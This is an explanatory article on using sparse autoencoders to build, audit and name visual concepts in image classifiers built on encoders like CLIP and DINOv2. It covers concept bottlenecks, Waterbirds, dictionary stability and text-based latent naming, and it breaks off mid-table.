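# Building, editing and debugging image classifiers with sparse dictionaries of visual concepts

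## What image encoders, sparse dictionaries and concept bottlenecks are

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as bird species or grades of arthritis. In a common design, a large neural network called the image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a much smaller function uses that list to choose a class. The numbers are not labeled, so an engineer cannot tell from them whether the classifier relied on the bird or on the lake behind it.

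A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the list of numbers an image encoder produces as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set, called its dictionary. Many of these vectors correspond to something a person would recognise, such as stripes, fog or a sleeping animal. People can use them to build a classifier that bases its decisions on named concepts, look for concepts it should not be using, and trace its mistakes to particular concepts.

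### Embeddings and patch tokens

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. The vector of numbers that comes out of a layer is an activation, and each number in it is one neuron. The vector at the end of an image encoder is the image's embedding. Researchers mostly compare two embeddings using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

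Many of the encoders relevant here are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A vision transformer cuts the image into equal squares. For example, it cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned matrix turns the pixels of each square into a vector (768 numbers in the "Base" size, 1,024 in "Large"), and a learned vector marks the square's position. The network also adds a class token, a vector that doesn't correspond to any square. Each layer mixes information among all these vectors but keeps their number and width the same, so every layer still has one vector per square, called a patch token. The class token's final state represents the whole image. A sparse autoencoder can decompose patch tokens or class tokens at any layer.

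### CLIP's shared space for images and text

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. At each training step, they embedded 32,768 image-text pairs and computed the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Training raised the similarity of the matching pairs and lowered that of the roughly one billion mismatched ones. This placed images and text in a shared space, where a photograph of a dog lies closer to "a photo of a dog" than to a sentence about aeroplanes.

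CLIP is popular in this field largely because it embeds images and text in the same space, so researchers can compare a direction they find among the image embeddings with the embeddings of words. DINOv2, another often-studied encoder, was trained on images alone and has no text encoder.

CLIP can also classify without any labelled images, called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a sentence, embeds the sentences and the image, and picks the class whose sentence is closest to the image. Given only the word "boxer", the text encoder can't distinguish the dog from the athlete, and Radford and colleagues got better results on a pet dataset by adding that the boxer is a type of pet. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, their best model reached 76.2% accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50, a conventional network trained on 1.28 million labelled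 examples.

Zero-shot classification is usually compared with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on labelled images while the encoder stays frozen. The probe computes each class score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Radford and colleagues point out that the zero-shot classifier is also linear, with weights that come from the text encoder. The probe's accuracy is therefore a rough upper limit for zero-shot accuracy, which was 10 to 25 percentage points lower on most of their datasets.

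### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

The images that most strongly activate a single neuron in an encoder often have very little in common, which makes it hard to find concepts by examining neurons one at a time. Neurons that respond to unrelated things are called polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows a CLIP neuron that fires for objects as different as cellphones and rulers.

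*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers the best-known explanation. A layer with d neurons can have at most d directions at right angles to one another, but there are far more than d visual concepts worth telling apart. The layer can represent more concepts if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The activation is then a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present, and measuring along one direction also picks up some of the others.

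The harm done by overlapping directions depends on how many concepts are present at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions, where the directions for red, green and blue lie 120 degrees apart. A purely green patch gives a reading of −½ along the red direction, where it should give 0. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, corrects that error. A patch that is both red and green gives a red reading of ½ where it should give 1, and the ReLU does not correct this. Overlap therefore does little harm as long as concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together. Consistent with this, the small networks in the 2022 paper, when trained on sparse features, represented more features than they had dimensions.

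A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, two concepts whose directions are at right angles will both affect the same two neurons if those directions run diagonally to the neuron axes. In either case, the practical advice is to look for directions instead of interpreting single neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

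Training a sparse autoencoder is a way to find such directions without labels. In the form that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) use in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, it has an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is an activation with d numbers, taken from the frozen image encoder. The vector f(x) has one number for each of the n latents, and n is usually much larger than d. Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 latents on a CLIP model whose layers are 768 wide, or 32 latents per neuron. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary vectors. Each latent's activation is how much of its dictionary vector goes into the reconstruction x̂. The two b vectors are learned offsets.

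Training minimises the loss

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

over a large number of activations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latent activations, multiplied by a constant λ that the engineer chooses. Without this penalty, nothing would stop the autoencoder from using thousands of latents for every image. A higher λ gives fewer active latents and a rougher copy. TopK versions get their sparsity more directly, by keeping the K largest activations and setting the rest to zero.

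In a made-up example with three neurons and six dictionary vectors, the encoder's rows equal the dictionary vectors, b_dec is zero, every entry of b_enc is −0.2, and λ is 0.4. The activation to explain is x = (3, 0.2, −2).

| Latent | Dictionary vector | Score before the ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | (1, 0, 0) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| bamboo | (−1, 0, 0) | −3.2 | 0 |
| fence | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
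| snow | (0, −1, 0) | −0.4 | 0 |
| wheel | (0, 0, 1) | −2.2 | 0 |
| feather | (0, 0, −1) | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Two latents are active, and the reconstruction is 2.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.8 × (0, 0, −1) = (2.8, 0, −1.8). It misses each coordinate by 0.2, for a squared error of 0.12. The penalty is 0.4 × 4.6 = 1.84, so the loss is 1.96. With b_enc at zero the reconstruction would be perfect, but "fence" would also be active at 0.2 and the penalty alone would be 2.08. Training therefore favors the two-latent reconstruction, which drops the faint trace of fence. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain, so "water" has an activation of 2.8 when its true strength is 3. Because of superposition, each neuron here represents two concepts, and in an image with equal amounts of water and bamboo the two would cancel and neither latent would fire.

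In a real dictionary, nobody knows beforehand what the latents stand for, and the loss has no term for whether a person can understand them. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* tries to measure this with a monosemanticity score, which is the similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit. The score matches human judgement reasonably well. When 71 people compared sets of images and picked the more coherent one, their majority answers agreed with the score 79.0% of the time, and 93.5% of the time where the scores differed most. In each of the five places the study examined in a large CLIP model, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best latent of a sparse autoencoder with 64 times as many units scored 1.00.

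These are top scores, and a dictionary 64 times wider has 64 times as many chances of producing a high one. A sparse autoencoder exactly as wide as the layer is a fairer comparison. At that width, the best latents of the study's TopK-type version still reached 0.57 to 0.73, so the gain is real, though it doesn't show much about the typical latent. In the wider literature, Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A coherent set of top images is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the concept.

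### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers were trying to make classifiers decide through readable concepts well before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of encoders like CLIP. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) named the approach and traced the idea to 2009 work on recognising faces and animals by their attributes. Its model has the form ŷ = f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into scores for k human-specified concepts and f computes the prediction ŷ from those scores alone.

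They tested this on knee x-rays, with ten clinical variables such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. People had labelled all the concepts in advance. On the birds, training f and g jointly gave an error of 19.9%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. Training g on the concept labels alone, with f fitted separately, gave about 24%. On the x-rays, the joint model did slightly better than the ordinary one. A concept model may be less accurate than an ordinary network, but users can correct it by hand. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can change that score and see how the predicted grade changes.

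This only helps if the score for "bone spur" depends on bone spurs. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) applied interpretability methods to trained bottlenecks and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input image. The bird labels make this plausible. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species, so every crow in the training data is labelled as having black wings, whether or not the photograph shows them. A network can then predict "black wings" correctly by recognising a crow from any cue. The joint model's low concept error (3.1%) doesn't rule this out.

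Concept labels are also expensive, and most datasets have none. CLIP removed the need for them, and has since become the predominant backbone for bottleneck models, according to *CHOQOLATE* (2026). In a typical version, the engineer asks a language model such as GPT-3 which features distinguish each class, then uses CLIP to score how well each image matches the resulting phrases. Accuracy is modestly lower than with a linear probe. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports ImageNet results with a mid-sized CLIP model for two such methods, Label-Free CBM (75.4%) and LaBo (78.9%), compared with 68.6% for zero-shot classification and 80.2% for the linear probe.

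Rao and colleagues object that nobody knows whether the encoder can detect the concepts on the list. Some of the concepts are not visual. If a language model generates "sings at night" for a nightingale, CLIP will return a similarity for that phrase as it does for any other, and the linear layer will use the number if it improves classification. The resulting explanation sounds plausible but is wrong, and the error does not show up in the accuracy figure.

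One way to build a concept bottleneck is to find the concepts first and name them afterwards. This method trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings, which yields whatever concepts the encoder already represents. It then names the latents by matching dictionary vectors to the embeddings of words, though these names may be wrong, and trains a linear classifier on top. The dictionary depends on the encoder but not on the task, so many classifiers can share it. However, users can't choose the concepts in advance, so if the dictionary has no latent for beak shape, the classifier can't use that concept.

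### Spurious correlations and the Waterbirds dataset

Readable concepts are most useful when a classifier has learned to rely on the wrong ones. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives examples. Most ImageNet pictures of the tench, a fish, show an angler holding it, and networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their x-rays.

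The standard test case is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of the same collection of photographs that served for the bottleneck experiments and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. Bird and background together define four groups:

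| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |

(Kirichenko and colleagues print these sizes against the wrong groups. The 95% rule, and Sagawa and colleagues' statement that the 56 are waterbirds on land, settle the order.)

A classifier that ignored the bird and looked only at the background would get 95% of the training images right, but it would get every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong. Average accuracy hides these errors, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any single group. To make this measurable, the test set splits each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training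 data, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

The 60.0% baseline depends on how the model is trained. Ordinary training gave 21.3% on the worst group with a strong penalty on large weights and 6.7% after a single pass over the data, while the average never fell below 93%. Kirichenko and colleagues got 73.8% from the same architecture on their own version of the data. An improvement in worst-group accuracy is therefore meaningful only relative to a baseline from the same paper. In a harder variant, Waterbirds-100, every training image has the matching background, so the two mixed groups are missing. Kirichenko and colleagues measured 38.4% in a comparable setting.

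They then showed their networks the same test birds on a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose to about 94%, even for the network that had never seen a mismatched background in training. The networks had already encoded the information needed to recognise the birds, but their final layers had put too much weight on the background.

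## Choosing which activations to decompose

Before training a sparse autoencoder, an engineer has to choose a layer of the image encoder and which tokens to take from it. Changing this choice later means training a new dictionary and redoing the names, classifiers and edits, because they all refer to the latents of the old one. The choice affects whether users can locate a concept in the image, how easily they can name it, and how much accuracy they lose.

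### One vector per image or one per patch

The simplest choice is CLIP's final image embedding, which Rao and colleagues used and which allows direct comparison with words. It also makes a latent's effect on a decision easy to calculate. If a linear classifier with weights w_c for class c receives the reconstruction in place of x, the class score, leaving aside a constant, is

w_c · b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) (w_c · dᵢ)

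where dᵢ is the dictionary vector of latent i. Each latent adds its activation times a fixed number, and no later layer can change the result.

Matching dictionary vectors to words is not straightforward. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on the final embeddings of CLIP and three similar models, using the images and captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Latents that respond only to images or only to text accounted for almost all the activation. Even so, many dictionary vectors were nearly perpendicular to the directions that separate images from text, so matching those vectors to words can still work.

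A bigger drawback is that one vector summarises the whole picture. If a "net" latent is active, the picture probably contains a net, but the activation doesn't show where. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) worked with class tokens and needed a separate attribution method to draw heat maps of the regions behind a latent's activation.

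A dictionary for patch tokens directly gives each concept's position in the image. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) built one called PatchSAE and used it to study how CLIP changes when people adapt it to new tasks. PatchSAE takes every token, including the class token, from the output of layer 11 (of 12) in CLIP ViT-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP encoder. It has 49,152 latents, 64 for each of the layer's 768 neurons, and they trained it on about 2.6 million ImageNet samples with the loss described earlier.

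Each patch has its own latent activations, so users can display a latent as a soft mask over the image. To get one number per image, Lim and colleagues count the patches where the latent's activation exceeds 0.2. In two pictures of hens with different styles and backgrounds, the same "hen" latent was active on both birds, while the "yellow" and "net" latents were each active in only one picture. Checking whether a classifier relies on the bird or its surroundings requires this kind of separation.

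Naming these latents is harder. Layer-11 activations have to pass through CLIP's last layer and a projection before they are comparable with text, so the cosine similarity between a layer-11 dictionary vector and a word's embedding is meaningless. Lim and colleagues instead identify each latent by its reference images, the ones that activate it most. An engineer also can't calculate a latent's effect on the class scores with a formula like the one above, and has to measure it by changing the latent and running the rest of the network.

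PatchSAE also has more active latents to interpret, about 149 per token, compared with about 25 for a dictionary trained with the same settings on class tokens only.

Deeper encoder layers seem to give more useful concepts for classification. Lim and colleagues trained dictionaries at layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 and compared them on a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The top latents at layer 11 responded to the bridge, those at layers 5 and 8 responded to its triangular shape, and those at layer 2 were hard to interpret. This is only one image, but Olson and colleagues found a similar trend in a 40-layer DINOv2 model. They looked for latents that respond to every ImageNet class in some broader category and to nothing else. Layer 36 had 90 such latents covering more than one class, including latents for whales, woodwind instruments and warships. At layer 24, most latents responded either to a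 single class or to a large mixture of unrelated ones.

### Statistics for sorting latents

Nobody can inspect 49,152 latents by hand, so Lim and colleagues compute a few statistics to decide which ones to look at first.

A latent's activation frequency is the share of images on which it is active. A very high frequency can mean that the latent represents a common concept or that it is noisy and has no clear meaning. The mean activation over the images where a latent is active is a rough measure of confidence, and latents with high means are more likely to be meaningful.

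Label entropy measures how widely a latent's activation spreads over the classes. For each class c, let p_c be the share of the latent's total activation that comes from images of that class. The entropy is then

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

The entropy is 0 if all the activation comes from one class, and about 2.3 if ten classes contribute equally. Among interpretable latents, low entropy suggests a specific kind of object, and high entropy suggests something many classes share, such as an artistic style. Entropy doesn't distinguish a "dog" latent from a "blue" latent, since both respond to many classes. Lim and colleagues therefore also use the standard deviation of the class labels, which ImageNet orders by meaning. The standard deviation is low for "dog", because dog breeds have nearby labels, and high for "blue".

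The researchers plotted each latent's activation frequency against its mean activation and saw two large clusters. Many latents in the cluster that activated rarely and weakly were uninterpretable, especially those with high entropy. The cluster that activated often and strongly contained more interpretable latents. They caution that these statistics don't guarantee a latent is interpretable.

Low entropy isn't always desirable, either. A latent that responds only to hens is a readable concept, but it hardly explains why a classifier that uses it predicts "hen."

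### The accuracy lost in reconstruction

A dictionary reconstructs activations imperfectly, and the errors can affect the rest of the network. Lim and colleagues measured this effect with zero-shot classification on ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 68.25% with the original layer-11 activations to 64.82% with PatchSAE's reconstruction. With every latent set to zero, it was 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes.

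The reconstruction error depends partly on the sparsity penalty. In a test on the class tokens of a larger CLIP model, Lim and colleagues made the penalty ten times stronger. The number of active latents fell from 29 to about 6, and the squared error rose from 0.0026 to 0.0069.

Someone who only wants to remove a concept can avoid most of this drawback. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, subtracts a single latent's contribution from the original activation and leaves the rest unchanged, including the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct. That part may still contain some of the concept. A concept bottleneck can't use this method because it has to make its decisions from the latents.

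Olson and colleagues trained new classifiers on the latents rather than passing reconstructions to existing ones. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 79.67% to 81.85% for CLIP but lowered it from 80.14% to 78.28% for a ResNet. They did not tune the baselines extensively, so part of the gain for CLIP may be an artefact. PatchSAE's 3.4-point loss is for one dictionary in one layer, so engineers should measure the loss for their own dictionaries.

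### The training images limit the concepts

An autoencoder learns a separate latent for a concept only if doing so lowers the training loss. A latent for a concept missing from the training images can't lower the loss, and a latent for a rare concept barely does. Training a dictionary on ImageNet therefore doesn't favor a latent for bone spurs, even if the encoder's activations distinguish knees with spurs from knees without them.

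Lim and colleagues found that PatchSAE's latents keep their meaning on other datasets. A "Christmas" latent picked out Christmas-themed images from collections of flowers, pets and food. A "hockey" latent had low activations on the flower and pet pictures, as it should, since they show no hockey. This is good evidence that existing latents transfer, but it doesn't show whether the dictionary has the latents a new task needs.

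Olson and colleagues trained both dictionary and classifier on ImageNet, then tested them on images of the same kinds of object in other styles, with mixed results. For DINOv2, using the dictionary lowered accuracy on paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions from 75.15% to 66.31%, perhaps because it lacked concepts for them. But accuracy on pencil sketches rose slightly, from 62.18% to 63.38%. It is safest to train the dictionary on images like those the classifier will be used on, and to check that it contains the important concepts before building on it.

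The most heavily used concepts depend less on the data. Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the ratio of image to text embeddings from 5:1 to 1:5. A higher share of images produced more image latents, but a similar set of strongly active latents appeared in every mix.

### Whether two training runs find the same latents

An autoencoder's weights start at random values that depend on a number called the seed. If a latent reflects something in the image encoder, a second dictionary trained with a different seed should contain it too.

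Differences between dictionaries trained with different seeds matter most when someone uses a dictionary to audit an existing classifier. A second dictionary might divide up the "water" concept differently, or lack it, and the audit could then reach another conclusion. A concept bottleneck is less affected because the dictionary is part of the classifier. If its "water" latent has a large weight, that is a fact about the classifier regardless of what another seed would have produced, though it may still be a poor guide to how the encoder works.

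The usual test pairs each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairs that maximize the total cosine similarity between dictionary vectors. Papadimitriou and colleagues did this for five dictionaries of 4,096 latents on SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP. The average similarity was 0.16 across all latents, but 0.92 for the 512 most active, which account for about 99% of all activation. The unstable remainder included coherent but rare concepts such as yaks. This matters to an auditor because spurious cues may also be rare. A hospital's metal token, for example, may appear in only a few x-rays.

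Similarity scores can also be misleading. Archetypal autoencoders, which build every dictionary vector as a weighted average of representative activations, had a reputation for stability. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, showed that the runs behind this reputation all began with the same dictionary, so their final agreement was weak evidence of stability. In their language-model test with random starting points, archetypal dictionaries converged more slowly than ordinary ones. Brzozowski and Chung also point out that activations often share a large average component, which makes unrelated vectors look similar. Among representative DINOv2 activations, the mean cosine similarity was 0.298 before they subtracted the average and about zero afterwards. This effect may also account for part of the 0.92 above, since image and text embeddings each occupy a narrow cone.

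Several groups are trying to make dictionaries more repeatable. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) ties each latent's encoder weights to its dictionary vector, which improved agreement for both ReLU and TopK versions. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind PatchSAE, attributes the problem to the encoder. A single encoder pass gives only approximate activations, and training then adjusts the dictionary to fit those errors. Its method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and solves for the best sparse activations separately for each input.

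On CLIP ViT-B/16 with 12,288 latents, about 9,000 of ConSDL's latents reappeared across seeds with a similarity above 0.7, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU autoencoder. But in a timing test on a language model with activations of the same width, ConSDL took about 11 times as long per token to train and nearly 60 times as long to run.

Choi and colleagues also generated artificial activations from known dictionaries, so they could check whether an autoencoder recovered the right directions. A ReLU autoencoder recovered 3,072 directions almost perfectly, with a mean similarity of 0.98 to the true ones. With 12,288 directions, the similarity fell to 0.37. PatchSAE has four times as many directions as that, though real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than artificial ones.

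Matching directions may not be enough for an auditor, who also wants to know whether removing matched latents has the same effect. Li tested this by removing a latent from one dictionary, removing its match from another, and comparing the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared size of the difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Each setting had five dictionaries, 640 sampled latents and 2,560 pairs.

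| Encoder and layer | Latents in dictionary | Active per token | Pairs that passed | Sampled latents that passed in all four other dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

The results were similar for the single image vector that a classifier would use, with 13% to 69% of pairs passing. No pair passed when the second dictionary had random directions, so the successes aren't due to chance. The failures may partly reflect the training, because Li used only 4,000 images per dictionary, and 552 active latents per token is hardly sparse. Dictionary size also seems to matter. At DINOv2's layer 11, 41% of pairs passed with 6,144 latents instead of 3,072. A smaller dictionary may therefore suit an audit better, though it would contain fewer concepts.

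Li also offers a cheaper check that doesn't require running the later layers. It computes

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the two dictionary vectors, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations across image tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. A value of at most 0.25 predicts a pass. Two latents of equal strength with c and ρ both at 0.9 score 0.38 and fail, although most people would call them a good match. With a threshold of 0.246, the rule was wrong on at most 42 of the 2,560 pairs in any setting when Li tried it on new images.

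An auditor still needs such checks when a latent's name seems sensible. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found plausible explanations even for language-model latents that did not reappear when training was repeated with another seed.

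## Naming latents by matching them to text embeddings

A newly trained dictionary is a list of thousands of unlabelled vectors, and a classifier built on it isn't readable until the latents have names. With a dictionary for CLIP's final image embeddings, an engineer can name each latent after the word whose text embedding is closest to the latent's dictionary vector. This doesn't require labelled images or a language model.

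### The Discover-then-Name procedure

Rao and colleagues trained their autoencoder on image embeddings from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images, and ignored the captions. Their main CLIP model has 1,024 numbers per embedding, and its dictionary had 8,192 latents. They then embedded the 20,000 most common English words with CLIP's text encoder and gave each latent the word with the highest cosine similarity:

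name(i) = arg max over words v of cos(dᵢ, T(v))

Here dᵢ is the dictionary vector of latent i and T(v) is the text embedding of the word v. (The paper's formula prints "arg min", which would choose the least similar word, but its text and overview figure both give the highest similarity.)

Latent i's dictionary vector is what this autoencoder would output if only that latent were active, with an activation of 1. The vector should therefore resemble the embedding of an image that contains only that latent's concept, and CLIP's training moved the embeddings of such images close to those of their captions.

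Suppose the vocabulary has only five words, and two latents have the following cosine similarities to them. All the numbers are invented.

| Word | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| fog | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| mist | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| smoke | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| bridge | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The procedure always returns a word, whether or not the latent has a meaning. It might name one latent "fog", which is probably right, and another "Tuesday", by a margin of 0.01, although no word fits it. This also happened in a bird classifier that Rao and colleagues later trained, where nine of the ten latents had ordinary names such as "sparrow", "gull" and "forest", but the tenth was called "clic".

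### How well the names fit

Rao and colleagues show sets of images for latents such as "turquoise", "sunglasses", "fog" and "asleep", and the names fit well. The "asleep" latent responds to sleeping animals of different species. But the researchers chose these examples from latents with high similarity to their names, so the examples show the method at its best.

A user study tested the names more fairly. The researchers ranked the latents by similarity to their assigned word, then drew five at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the bottom 2,000. For comparison, they drew nine ordinary neurons of the CLIP embedding in the same way and named them with CLIP-Dissect, an existing method for naming neurons. Participants saw the name of each latent or neuron with twelve of the images that activated it most, four from each of three datasets. They rated from 1 to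 5 whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the word described it.

The 22 people who responded found the latents more coherent than the neurons, and generally better named. Coherence ratings fell as similarity to the assigned word fell, and the group with the lowest similarity did poorly. Some latents had coherent images but an inaccurate name. The similarity score is therefore useful for deciding which names to distrust. However, fifteen latents are too few to set a cut-off, and the survey was only circulated internally.

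Rao and colleagues also compared names with human labels, using SUN Attributes, a set of scene photographs labelled with 102 attributes. They used the attributes as the vocabulary, discarded latents that matched poorly, and merged latents that received the same name. They predicted an attribute for an image if the attribute's merged activation exceeded a threshold set on separate images. They scored the predictions with the Jaccard index, which is the number of attributes both predicted and labelled, divided by the number predicted, labelled or both. If an image has six labelled attributes and six predicted ones, with two in common, the index is 2/10, or 20%.

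The average over all images was 18.3%. An earlier concept-discovery method scored 15.7% in a similar setting. Comparing the image embedding directly with each attribute's text embedding, without the dictionary, gave 22.0%. Using named latents therefore loses some accuracy, but much of the disagreement with the labels must come from CLIP or the labels themselves, because it remains without the latents.

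### The effect of the vocabulary

A latent can only receive a name that is on the list. In the invented example, removing "fog" from the list would change latent A's name to "mist", which does little harm. Removing "mist" as well would change the name to "smoke", which is wrong, and the only warning would be the lower similarity of 0.31.

Rao and colleagues found two latents that were both named "bridges", although their images showed different kinds of bridge. When they added more specific phrases to the vocabulary, the latents became "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge". When they instead removed the original name, the latents became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. Two "tree" latents likewise became "christmas tree" and "tree in field" with a larger vocabulary, and "ornaments" and "branches" with a smaller one.

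The name "Prague" presumably arises because CLIP has seen many captions that mention Prague next to pictures of its bridge. But it would mislead someone auditing a classifier, who might think the classifier relies on recognising a city when it relies on the shape of a bridge.

Adding words only requires embedding them and repeating the comparison, so an engineer working on birds should add the names of species, body parts and habitats before naming any latents. This only helps if the dictionary has latents for those concepts, and Rao and colleagues found no highly fine-grained concepts, such as the parts of a bird's body, in their CC3M dictionaries.

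### How the modality gap weakens the match

The procedure assumes that a concept has the same direction in image embeddings as in text embeddings. CLIP's training only requires an image to be closer to its own caption than to other captions, which can happen even if all the image embeddings are some distance from all the text embeddings. This offset between image and text embeddings is called the modality gap.

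In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP embeddings of COCO images and captions. Cosine similarities were mostly well above zero between pairs of images and between pairs of captions, but much closer to zero between images and captions. The image and text embeddings therefore occupy separate narrow cones.

A constant offset does less damage to naming than one might expect. Scale every word embedding to length 1 and write it as m + r_v, where m is the average of all the word embeddings and r_v is what distinguishes word v. For a dictionary vector d, also of length 1, the cosine similarity is then

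cos(d, T(v)) = d · m + d · r_v

The first term is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect which word scores highest, but it does differ between latents. A latent whose dictionary vector points towards the text cone will have a higher similarity to every word, which makes its name look more reliable than it is. This matters when the similarity score is used as a filter. Subtracting m from the word embeddings before comparing them removes the shared term.

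A more serious problem arises if the concepts themselves have different directions in the image and text embeddings. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, tested this on CLIP and three similar models. They trained one autoencoder on COCO's image embeddings and another on its caption embeddings. They then looked for pairs of latents, one from each autoencoder, that tended to be active for the same image-caption pairs, and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between their dictionary vectors.

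Pairs whose activations were more strongly correlated had closer vectors, but even for pairs with a correlation of 0.8 or more, the distances were not concentrated near zero. An image latent and a text latent for baseball, whose activations had a correlation of 0.67, had a cosine distance of 0.42 (a similarity of only 0.58). The distance for a "policeman" pair was 0.50. Some of this distance may come from the autoencoders, since dictionaries trained on the same images with different seeds also differ.

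Lee and colleagues also connect these differences to the modality gap. In their model, an image embedding is Σ zᵢφᵢ and its caption's embedding is Σ zᵢψᵢ, where zᵢ is the strength of concept i and φᵢ and ψᵢ are its directions in images and text. If φᵢ and ψᵢ were equal for every concept, the two embeddings would be equal and there would be no gap. The model assumes a caption expresses every concept in the image at the same strength as the image does. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, so part of the gap may have another cause.

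A similarity of 0.58 is enough to name a latent correctly as long as every wrong word has a lower similarity. That seems likely for baseball, which has few closely related concepts, but is less certain for concepts that have many, such as dog breeds or kinds of weather.

### Training a dictionary on images and captions together

One response is to train a single dictionary on both images and captions, so that each dictionary vector represents the same concept in both. Ordinary training doesn't achieve this, since Papadimitriou and colleagues' dictionaries contain latents that respond to only one modality. If one latent responds to pictures of dogs and another to sentences about dogs, the picture latent is no easier to name than before.

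Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training to encourage shared latents. They feed the autoencoder an image and its caption as a pair and add this penalty to the reconstruction errors:

λ Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

where zᵢ and wᵢ are latent i's activations for the image and the caption. Suppose the image and the caption each need one latent with an activation of 1. If they use different latents, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. If they use the same one, it is √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the shared latent. In a second version, they also switch off the same random 20% of latents for both members of the pair at each training step, which forces them to choose from the same remaining set.

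They prove that whenever a fully split dictionary exists, so does one in which every image shares latents with its caption, using at most one more active latent per embedding. But the proof adds a new dictionary vector for every image-caption pair, which would be millions for CC3M. It shows that splitting is avoidable in principle but gives little evidence about dictionaries of a practical size.

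Kaushik and colleagues measured how much the two modalities share by doing zero-shot classification with latent activations instead of embeddings. If an image and the name of its class activate no latents in common, their similarity is zero and classification is impossible. All the dictionaries in this comparison had 8,192 latents, with at most 32 active, and decomposed the same CLIP encoder. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes.

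| Representation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
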